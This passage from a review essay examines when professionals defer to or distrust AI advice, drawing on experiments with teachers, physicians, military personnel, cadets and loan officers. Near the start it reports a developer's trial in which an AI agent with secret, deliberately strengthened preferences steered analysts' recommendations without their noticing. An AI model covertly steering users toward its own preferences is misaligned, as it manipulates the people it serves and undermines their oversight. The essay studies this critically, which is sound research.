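The agent had less influence on the analysts' final recommendations. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured a different approach. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a p-value for this effect of 0.037 before adjustment for the analysts' characteristics and 0.069 in the main analysis. Both values come from one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them, putting both above the usual threshold of 0.05. By this stage the analysts had their calculated results and a target for how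 much the programme should raise productivity, which gave them a firmer basis for their recommendations than the agent's opinion. Their earlier choices could still have affected those calculations.

The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, so its influence in everyday use may be weaker. They also acknowledge that the trial covered only one task, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases*. The trial had no human adviser for comparison, and a confident colleague with the same arguments might have persuaded just as many analysts.

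The developer was studying its own product, so an independent team should repeat the trial. A company has little obvious reason to exaggerate its product's hidden influence over customers, but the results that favour the product need more caution. The 50 analysts with the agent took a median of 65 minutes, and three made serious errors. Another 11 analysts took a median of 90 minutes without it and made serious errors in six cases. They had chosen to work alone and were less experienced on average, so the difference can't be attributed to the agent.

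### Which kind of expertise helps?

None of the three studies varied pressure, and they tested the three kinds of expertise unevenly.

| | Teachers | Physicians | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | High for the task; years of teaching made no difference | Medical training, but an invented disease | Experience in causal inference |
| AI expertise | Only self-rated skill with technology; the AI label had a clear effect among the more confident | Only attitudes to AI, with no clear link to treatment | Main results don't distinguish analysts by it |
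| Tool expertise | None: one mark from an unknown system | 60 cases with feedback, but little learning on average | Experience of Claude Code could not reveal its secret instructions |
| Familiar rival source | Counting the correct answers | None, only the recoveries they observed | Their own methods, and sometimes a stated view |
| Complexity or stress | Simple task, no added pressure | High uncertainty, no added pressure | Complex task, with no easier version for comparison |

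Other evidence suggests that expertise can protect people from wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a diagnostic task in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced physicians did. Xu, explaining the results, says experts can test an AI's explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. The more experienced pathologists also relied on AI less than their junior colleagues did.

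Xu's account helps explain why expertise offered so little protection in two of the new studies. Physicians knew nothing about Lyndsay syndrome that could contradict the AI, and the analysts' knowledge supported both options. The account doesn't explain the results for the teachers, who had the evidence against the mark on the same page. They recognized the error easily but had difficulty overruling it completely.

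Great skill doesn't guarantee protection either. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Deferring to an aid to the same extent can hurt a skilled reader and help a less skilled one. If a tool finds 80% of difficult cancers, a reader who finds 90% alone will miss more by deferring to it, while a reader who finds 60% will miss fewer.

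Experts may also be worse at noticing the influence. In another experiment that The Transmitter describes, researchers altered the listing prices of houses and asked estate agents and students to value them. The listing price swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement. No AI was involved, but their answers resemble those of the analysts who regarded the AI agent's recommendation as their own. Professionals can easily produce good reasons for a judgement, which may make it harder for them to see what actually shaped it.

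The evidence on AI expertise is much thinner. Some teachers felt confident with technology, but that doesn't show they knew how a marking system goes wrong, and someone can like or dislike AI without understanding it. A better test would be to train some professionals to recognize typical AI errors and compare them with untrained colleagues.

Some evidence on tool expertise comes from Claude Code's ordinary users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of its own usage data. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on 9% of steps compared with 5%. They may have learned when to leave it alone and when to step in, which would be a sign of tool expertise. They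 may also have given it harder work that needed more interruptions. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how many of the agent's mistakes each group missed.

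## When do experts distrust the machine instead?

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. They were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than from a human. Smaller experiments with American cadets, Australian trainee officers and master's students also found little deference to AI.

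### Israeli personnel and proposed strikes

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without empirical evidence, that soldiers will approve whatever targets an AI system recommends. He tested this assumption with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, almost certainly in the same research as *Black Box Warfare*. A University of Haifa project page written before the results, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, outlines the design. Participants would assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts, so the researchers could see whether the source changed participants' decisions.

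The gap between the two sources was widest when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians or their property). It narrowed when participants saw more of the information behind a recommendation. The researchers claim in their abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), that this reduced the aversion, while Shereshevsky writes that it "eliminated the gap". Both can be true if the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero. A reader commented under Schneier's post that participants saw the source data only in the second experiment. If so, the researchers were comparing two separate experiments, and another difference between them may explain part of the change.

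Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky gives the size of the gap, and in research this large a small gap can be statistically significant. If each experiment had about 1,000 participants, split evenly between the two sources, and each participant made one decision, a difference of about six percentage points in approval would be statistically significant. The aversion could therefore be real without changing many decisions.

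The result also doesn't show that the participants were wrong to prefer people. The strike was imaginary, so there was no correct answer to compare their decisions with, and an officer may have good reason to prefer a human analyst she can question.

Aversion also doesn't rule out over-trust. Suppose officers approve 80 of every 100 strikes that human analysts propose and 70 of every 100 that an AI proposes. They are averse to the AI, but if only 50 of its 100 proposals are justified, they have still approved at least 20 that they should have rejected. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and the participants clearly didn't favour the machine over people. The researchers would have to include AI recommendations that other available evidence contradicted to learn whether participants relied on it too much.

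### Cadets who kept their own answers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) did include wrong advice. In May 2025, the researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet classified ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or fully hidden.

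In most rounds, the cadet then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from a public survey in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, had attended university and were 25 or younger.

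| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed it after a human analyst's advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed it when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in easier rounds (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

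Kahn and colleagues report overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in one place, and 14% and 23% in another, without explaining the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public.

The cadets changed their answers about as often for an algorithm as for an analyst, so they didn't distrust algorithms in particular. They switched nearly twice as often for a tested adviser, which was sensible because testing was the only information they had about its reliability. The matched public showed no clear difference in either comparison.

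Kahn and colleagues also report high rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but these figures are probably misleading. They define aversion as rejecting correct AI advice, and say they analyzed only easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the analysis appears to include nearly all easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in about four of every nine rounds, so the 516 rounds analyzed are close to the total of about 524 easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice.

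The 44% figure seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who correctly called a plane friendly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms. If so, the figure is a poor measure of how often cadets turned down good advice.

The same problem probably makes the rates for wrong advice too low. With only two possible answers, someone whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice and couldn't switch to it. The public were wrong more often in practice, so the true gap between the groups may be larger than 18.2% versus 8.3%.

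Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the gap, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets scored higher on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, averaging 0.41 out of 1 compared with 0.25. But within each group, the researchers found no clear link between following wrong advice and this index, practice scores or general trust in AI. Being a West Point cadet was the only clear predictor, and cadets had about 60% lower odds of following wrong advice.

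Something about the cadets protected them, but it may not have been their knowledge of AI. The two groups also differed in nationality, sex, and how they were selected. They took part three years apart, while AI tools were spreading. A stronger test would randomly assign some cadets to the AI training and make others wait for it.

The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 compared with 0.59), yet they followed its wrong advice less often. They were also more excited about AI but less inclined to think it more accurate than humans. Beliefs about accuracy may matter more when someone must choose between an AI's answer and their own.

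The cadets had military training but weren't veterans, and nobody gave them reasons for the AI's advice. They could fall back on something familiar, their own view of the aircraft. The task was hurried and sometimes ambiguous, so its conditions were close to those in the claim about experts, but the cadets still rarely abandoned their own answers.

### Soldiers, students and unwelcome advice

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team, watched 12 short film clips, and decided whether to shoot the person in each. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, some of which were wrong. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

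The labels did not change how often the trainees decided correctly by a statistically significant amount. Correct labels appeared to help in two of four analyses, hurt in one and make no difference in the other, always within the margin of error. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but its results show no sign that trainees deferred to the labels.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes over an unfamiliar technology whose workings they couldn't see. If so, opacity made them prefer the source they knew, the opposite of what the claim that experts over-trust opaque systems predicts. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be inaccurate. The experiment can't show how much either factor mattered, because every trainee heard the warning and could see the scene. A label that identifies a rifle also adds little if the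 rifle is in plain view.

*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of algorithm aversion. In this study, 57 master's students received eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center, each with a final recommendation attributed to either a human expert or an AI algorithm. The students tended to disagree with recommendations they believed came from AI.

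Students with more security expertise tended to agree with the recommendations, while expertise in machine learning had no effect. Those with more security expertise may have been better at recognizing sound advice. Van Gerwen and colleagues caution that extending the results to professional practice would require more experiments with experienced security professionals.

### Aversion and appreciation

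Psychologists have documented both aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use its forecasts, even when it had outperformed a human. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found what they called algorithm appreciation, in which lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) reviews later research on aversion, which found that people accept an algorithm more readily when they have some control over its forecast. They are averse partly because they find human reasoning easier to understand. Bogert and colleagues found signs of both aversion and appreciation in their crowd-counting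 experiments. People relied more on the algorithm for harder photographs but discounted its bad advice more heavily. Expert resistance has also been less consistent in recent studies. The West Point cadets gave little weight to advice from either source, while analysts working with Claude Code usually followed the agent.

### Why the results differ

People deferred to AI in some experiments and resisted it in others, and the experiments differed in several ways at once.

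| | When the advice came | What people could judge it by | Their choice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone simulation | After a first answer | A fading memory and the robot's admission that it could err | Fire or withdraw | Reversed most answers when the robot disagreed |
| Greek teachers | Before their own mark | The student's correct answers | Set a mark | Corrected harsh AI marks less than a colleague's |
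| Physicians | Before each treatment | Patients' recoveries | Treat or not | Treated according to false labels |
| West Point | After a first answer | The plane's features and how well tested the adviser was | Friend or enemy | Rarely changed their answers |
| Australian trainees | During the clip | Their own view and a warning about errors | Shoot or not | No detectable effect |
| Israeli personnel | With the proposed strike | The intelligence, in more detail for some | Approve or reject a strike | Approved fewer strikes from AI than from people |

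Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies used different comparisons. In the drone simulation, people followed random advice from a robot, but there was no human adviser for comparison. The Israeli experiments compared AI with people, but couldn't show how often participants accepted bad advice from either. Participants in both sets of studies might have followed a machine too often and a human even more often.

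Giving an answer first doesn't explain the difference either, because people did so in both the drone simulation and the West Point experiment. But the two groups had different evidence of their own. The drone participants had only a brief memory of a photograph, while in the easier West Point rounds, people could see enough of each aircraft to check it against a guide. Someone with good evidence has less reason to change an answer, whatever they think of AI.

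Researchers have tested parts of this explanation with lay people. Bogert and colleagues made the task harder, and Swaroop and colleagues changed whether the advice came before or after a first answer. No experiment in the table varied only the quality of professionals' own evidence, so the idea that it explains the difference between the drone and West Point results remains a conjecture.

Seeing an algorithm err can also make people use it less, as Dietvorst and colleagues showed, but people have to recognize the errors. The physicians saw outcomes that contradicted the AI's labels and still failed to notice the problem. Most people in the smoke-filled hallway followed a robot that they had seen fail at a different task. At West Point, merely describing an adviser as less tested halved the cadets' switching rate.

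The Israeli result seems to conflict with the one at Tapestry, where allocators accepted more recommendations from a black box than from an interpretable model. The results may differ because the experiments showed participants different things. The interpretable model at Tapestry showed allocators a simple calculation they could dispute, while the extra detail in the Israeli experiment appears to have been about the target and may have given participants new facts.

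Li and colleagues' economic model predicts this contrast, because new facts persuade an expert more reliably than a different weighing of facts she already has. But the contrast might also arise because participants at Tapestry compared two algorithms, while those in Israel compared an algorithm with a person. An experiment could test the model's explanation directly by showing some officers new facts about a target and showing others only how the AI weighed facts they already knew.

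#### Blame and irreversible decisions

The Israeli personnel were most averse to AI when a strike would harm more civilians or their property. This is good evidence that the consequences of a decision affect how people respond to AI. It doesn't show which aspect of the consequences matters, because a strike with more collateral damage is a harder moral choice, does more irreversible harm, and exposes the officer to more blame.

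Neither morality nor irreversibility alone explains the results. The drone participants often followed the robot in simulated life-or-death decisions, while the security students resisted AI on a technical question. The Greek teachers' marks raised a question of fairness, but a school can change a mark, and the teachers corrected the AI's harsh marks less. These comparisons involve different people doing different tasks, so they can rule out simple rules but can't establish what caused the differences.

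Blame could make people rely on AI more or less. Dobos and colleagues describe moral buffering, in which people defer to a machine because sharing responsibility makes them feel less guilty. According to the University of Haifa's project page, people may instead avoid AI because it is unclear who would be accountable for its mistakes. The experiments in the table didn't isolate the effect of blame, so both ideas remain conjecture. Researchers could test them by telling some participants that they alone would answer for a bad decision and others that the system's developers would share the blame.

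The effect of doing nothing may also matter. In the Israeli experiment, holding back meant rejecting the proposed strike, while a teacher who made no change left the AI's mark in place. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for equally harmful action. A cautious person might therefore reject an AI's proposed strike but accept its mark, even if they trusted both systems equally.

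This idea is also untested, and it doesn't explain the drone results, because those participants had to answer again after the robot spoke. In a direct test, some officers could be required to approve each simulated strike, while others could only stop strikes that would otherwise go ahead. If inaction matters, the second group would let more bad recommendations through.

#### Distrust under stress, and deference under orders

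Stress can also lead people to reject a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. In the Patriot accidents, a wrong classification by the system contributed to the deaths of friendly airmen. Always trusting the system, or always trusting the crew, would have failed in one of these cases.

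Reports from the war in Gaza seem to contradict the Israeli experiments more directly. Serhan (2024) reported in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare Norm* that Israeli officers said they sometimes deferred to programs that suggested bombing targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites reports that human checks lasted less than a minute. Its author suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and fatigue were likely causes.

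Others dispute how much of this was automation bias. Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender, one of the Israeli targeting systems, reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. A Georgia Tech article (2026) argues that lax rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias. These are interpretations of wartime events, and nobody randomly assigned officers to different rules or workloads.

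The reports and the experiments can still both be accurate. An officer might prefer a human analyst when asked about a single strike, then approve an AI's targets quickly when commanders expect many of them. Her distrust of AI would then do little to protect civilians unless the rules gave her the time and authority to reject its recommendations.

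## Why do people trust technology they do not understand, and is it reasonable?

Participants in the drone simulation had no evidence that the robot was good at its task, yet they usually changed their answers when it disagreed. People may trust a system they can't see into because it has done well before, because they think they understand it, because it did well at something else, or because they assume machines are impartial. Some would rather not know the reasons for its answers, and some may prefer having an answer to having none. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others, and nearly all of it comes from lay people.

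### Track record

People with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually learn to trust the device. In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) uses this example to show that people can come to trust a black box through its results.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, 2024) compared how seeing an AI's results and understanding how it works affect people's trust in it. They asked 1,511 people online to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants gave each of 12 couples a likelihood from 0% to 100%, based on details such as their ages and how they had rated each other. They then went through the couples again, saw an AI's prediction for each, and could revise their own.

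Some participants saw only the AI's prediction. Others also saw a list of the factors that mattered most to the AI, either in general or for that particular couple. In each group, some people also learned the real outcome after each final answer. This outcome feedback reliably increased the weight of advice. Neither kind of list had a robust effect, though the lists only explained the model and did not make it interpretable.

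| Fall in average error after seeing the AI's prediction | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI's prediction only | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| With the factors that mattered in general | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| With the factors that mattered for this couple | 15.8% | 21.4% |

The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so people who saw the outcomes usually had good reason to follow it more. But their accuracy improved less than one would expect from their reliance on it. With or without this feedback, 57% to 59% of predictions got better after the AI's advice and 21% to 24% got worse. Both the improvements and the losses were larger with feedback. People seem to have learned to make bigger changes without getting much better at telling when to make them.

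Some of those changes made little sense. Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of someone who predicts 25%, sees the AI predict 50%, and moves to 75%, which is a weight of advice of 2. Other people moved away from the AI's prediction, especially after following it had made an earlier answer worse. That is an overreaction to a single failure, because an adviser that beats its user 70% of the time still does worse the other 30%.

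It is also easy to learn from predictions about second dates, because the outcome is soon known. A doctor who uses an AI system to predict a patient's risk of disease may wait years to find out whether it was right. Ahn and colleagues cite research by Lu and Yin, who found that people with little feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them. An expert who does this will think highly of a system that makes the same mistakes she does. Even immediate feedback may not help, since the physicians who saw 60 patients' outcomes failed to notice that the AI's labels were meaningless.

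A good record doesn't guarantee trust either. Ahn and colleagues describe a review of 136 studies that compared algorithms with humans at predicting health outcomes. The algorithms did better in 64 studies, about equally well in 64 and worse in eight, but they were not widely used for health decisions.

### The feeling of understanding

*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, reports five experiments with 2,699 people. The experiments found that people overestimate how well they understand human doctors' decisions and consider algorithms harder to understand. Both beliefs make people reluctant to use medical AI.

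In a conference poster by Cadario (2020), people rated their understanding of a human provider at 5.31 on a seven-point scale and of an AI at 4.20. After an intervention, the ratings were 5.79 and 5.71, and the gap in people's willingness to use the two providers shrank from 0.57 points to 0.01.

*The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* attributes the illusion to projection. People assume that others think much as they do, especially people who seem similar to them. A patient can imagine looking at a mole and worrying about its shape, so she feels she knows how her dermatologist judged it. But she may know as little about the dermatologist's reasoning as about the AI's.

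This illusion favours doctors over machines, so it can't by itself explain over-trust in AI. But it suggests that people's willingness to use a system depends partly on whether they feel they understand it, and that feeling can be wrong. A chatbot that explains itself in fluent sentences seems more like a person than a risk score does, so people may project their own reasoning onto it too. This is a conjecture, since the experiments compared doctors with medical algorithms, not chatbots.

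Other people trust that someone else has understood the system and don't try to understand it themselves. Some of the patients interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* weren't worried about understanding an AI's decisions because they trusted doctors' judgement and regulatory standards. Similarly, the allocators at Tapestry took reassurance from colleagues who had helped to test the black box.

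This borrowed trust is reasonable if somebody in the chain has checked the system. It is unfounded if the patient assumes the doctor checked, the doctor assumes the hospital did, and the hospital relied on the manufacturer's brochure. But people don't automatically give it. In a US survey, *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, respondents split almost evenly on whether they would trust their own doctor to use AI to diagnose them.

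### Success at something else

A system's record can also mislead people if they apply that record to the wrong task. Shen distinguishes two ways a system can be used outside the conditions it was trained for. It may do the same task with unfamiliar data, as when a system trained on adults' X-rays reads a child's, or it may face a different task. Shen warns that performance on one task can have little bearing on performance on another.

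It is sensible to expect a person who does one task well to do similar tasks well. A radiologist who is excellent at chest X-rays probably reads other scans fairly well, because they apply the same training and care to both. An AI system's skill at one task doesn't necessarily extend to similar tasks.

There is little direct evidence that this habit causes over-trust. Goulas and colleagues suggested that it made technologically confident teachers slow to correct an AI's harsh marks, but they didn't test this. Volunteers who had seen the evacuation robot fail still followed it, so they didn't carry its failure over to the new task. If people carry over successes but not failures, they will over-trust most systems. Researchers could test this by showing people an AI that does well or badly at one task and then having it advise them on another.

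### The belief that machines are impartial

Respondents to the US healthcare survey thought doctors were more likely than AI to make culturally biased decisions, but they still strongly preferred doctors to make medical decisions. Believing that a machine is less biased is therefore not enough to make people rely on it. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It*, people resist medical AI partly because they think it ignores their individual needs, performs worse than doctors and can't be held accountable for mistakes.

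People also seem to forgive a machine's bias more easily than a person's. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which people were less outraged when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did, and more forgiving still after an explanation of how the AI had learned its bias from historical data. They may have excused the AI because a machine doesn't intend harm. The finding doesn't show that they thought the AI was objective, because they knew it had discriminated.

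An algorithm applies the same rule to everyone, which is one kind of impartiality. But if a bank refused too many minority applicants in the past, a model trained to imitate its decisions will also refuse too many. The Greek teachers' own ratings of the AI did not fit a related idea, that people read harshness in a machine as competence. People do believe that machines are impartial, but the evidence that this belief makes them over-rely on machines is weak.

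### Choosing not to know

A system can also remain a black box because its user prefers not to look inside. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked people online to act as loan officers for a private US lender and allocate real $10,000 loans between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others could earn a dollar if the loan was repaid.

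About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. These rates probably don't describe exactly the same people, because Chan's plan for the study, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), was to let only about a quarter of participants decide whether to see the risk scores.

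People who would earn a bonus if the loan was repaid were more likely to look at the risk scores and less likely to look at the reasons. Altiorem reports that the bonus increased avoidance of the reasons by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies a rise from about 45% of participants to about 54%. When the experiment drew attention to auditing the AI for fairness, the increase was about 10 points.

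The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. It also shrank when he described the explanations as purely financial. If people with the larger bonus had simply disliked reading explanations, they would have avoided these versions too. Many people with the fixed bonus also declined to look, although their bonus did not depend on the loan. They may have wanted to avoid the effort of reading.

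Not knowing the reasons for an AI's output is convenient because it lets people avoid an unpleasant choice. Suppose a loan officer learns that the AI gave a borrower a high risk rating partly because she is a Black woman. He can override the AI and perhaps lose his bonus, or follow it knowing that he is discriminating. If he doesn't look at the reasons, he can follow the AI and assume that it based the rating on income. Altiorem calls this "moral wiggle room".

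When the explanation showed that race and gender had contributed to the higher risk rating, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. Altiorem describes this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%, so most participants still didn't override the AI. The effect was the same after Chan accounted for participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy, so doubts about accuracy don't explain it.

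In another part of the experiment, people could reduce the earnings of participants who had accepted a biased recommendation. Their penalties were 51% higher for participants who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered. Avoiding the explanation may therefore protect people's self-image better than their reputation.

The experiment shows that opacity can depend on the user as well as the system. A bank that buys a system with explanations may find that its staff use it as a black box, particularly if the bank pays them according to repayments. But the participants weren't professional loan officers, and their behaviour isn't quite over-trust, because they may have judged the AI's accuracy correctly.

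### Losing "I don't know"

Someone who doubts an AI and also doubts their own judgement can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They could always say they didn't know or leave the answer blank.

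Some participants had no AI, while others could ask one for advice. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and they chose a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money when they declined to answer.

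| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Experiment 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Experiment 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Experiment 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Experiment 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Experiment 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
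| Experiment 4 (automatic advice), no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Experiment 4 (automatic advice), money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every experiment, the AI's wrong advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. People with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. In experiment 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 for people with the AI and 30 for people without it.

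When no money was at stake, a wrong answer cost nothing, so it was reasonable to type in the AI's answer on the chance that it was right. The paid versions are better evidence of over-trust. For someone who thinks their answer has a probability p of being correct:

expected gain in cents = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is positive only if p is above one half. In experiment 3, people without the AI got 27% of the paid questions right and 32% wrong, so they lost an average of half a cent per question. People with the AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of 6 cents per question. The money made them somewhat more cautious. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake.

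Marcoccia and colleagues don't establish why people stopped saying "I don't know". They leave three possibilities open: people may trust the AI, they may see less downside in committing to an answer when one is available, or the AI's fluency may suppress the doubt that would normally make them pause. They also suggest that AI may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer.

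The confidence ratings, if sincere, fit a simpler account in which people kept a sensible threshold for answering but were wrong about the AI. In the paid version of experiment 2, people with the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, well above the 50 needed to make answering worthwhile. To show that the threshold had moved, researchers would need to find that people with the AI answered more often than equally confident people without it.

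Their belief that the AI would answer correctly wasn't absurd. The researchers tried three newer models, which all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Chatbots are also good at answering questions about plots and actors, which people write about constantly, so someone who had seen this might expect a chatbot to get the colour of a turtle right too. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, and a confident friend who gave the same wrong answers might have had the same effect.

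None of this involved professionals, but admitting uncertainty is important in their work. A doctor who says "I don't know" can order another test or ask a colleague. If an AI's answer makes her feel sure, she may do neither.

### The case for tested reliability

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and why lithium stabilizes mood is still uncertain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, report that the philosopher Alex John London uses these examples to defend black boxes in medicine. He argues that whether a treatment works matters more to patients than whether their doctor knows why, and that testing can establish that it works even if nobody knows the mechanism. He adds that the most accurate AI systems are often the hardest to understand. He concludes that a general preference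 for simpler but less accurate models will lead to more deaths, and he calls it a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the loss.

Shen goes further and argues that seeing inside a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it, while being able to run it at will is both. In his account, the trustworthiness of a system is a probability:

trustworthiness = P(the system succeeds on the tasks and cases that matter | evidence about its behaviour)

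Tests alone can provide evidence that a system is reliable, even if nobody understands how it works. Suppose a system is right on all 300 cases chosen at random from a hospital's records. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. A program also gives the same output whenever it gets exactly the same input, so testers can rerun it as often as they like, which they can't do with a human consultant, who gets tired.

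Defenders of black boxes add that human minds are opaque too. Doctors accept a colleague's opinion without seeing how she formed it, and people are often mistaken about their own reasons. One physician interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* admitted that much of what doctors believe they do correctly may be flawed. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a colleague can say that a case looks odd, answer questions about it, and take responsibility if she is wrong.

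Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with medicines defeats the case for a complete ban on black boxes, but argue that interpretable systems may still be better, for two reasons that don't depend on giving explanations special weight. First, the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may not be real, as Rudin also argues. Second, a system's effect on patients depends on what doctors do with its output, not just on its accuracy.

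An invented example shows how a less accurate system could do more good. Suppose a black box is right in 90 of 100 cases and doctors always follow it. An interpretable model is right in only 86, but its reasons let doctors correct 7 of its 14 errors, though they also reject one correct answer. The doctors are then right in 86 + 7 − 1 = 92 cases. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that insisting on the more accurate black box may itself be a lethal prejudice.

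That conclusion depends on how people use the reasons. At Tapestry, staff who could follow the model's workings overruled it more often and got worse results. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that doctors may refuse to use black boxes, which would waste their accuracy. Some of the interviewed physicians did say they would be sceptical of an unexplained diagnosis that differed from their own, but they may not act on that scepticism.

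The argument from reliability is sound for systems that have passed relevant tests, but it does not justify most of the trust that people showed in the experiments. Neither the drone participants nor the physicians had any test results to rely on. The West Point cadets came closest to the kind of trust London defends, since they gave more weight to a well-tested adviser.

### The case for reasons

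A test result is an average over the cases in the test. The argument for giving users a system's reasons rests on the premises that some cases in practice will differ from those in ways that affect the answer, and that the system's output may look the same on those cases as on any other. If so, a user who sees only the output can't tell when to stop relying on it. Reasons would help because they might show that the system depends on something missing or misleading in the case at hand.

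Suppose technicians at one hospital put a small marker on the scans of patients they already think are seriously ill. A system trained there could learn to detect the marker instead of the disease. It would do very well in tests at that hospital, then miss sick patients at another hospital that doesn't use markers. Shen acknowledges that deep networks routinely learn shortcuts like this. A doctor at the second hospital who saw only "no disease" would have no warning, but if she could see that the system was relying on a marker, she would know not to trust it.

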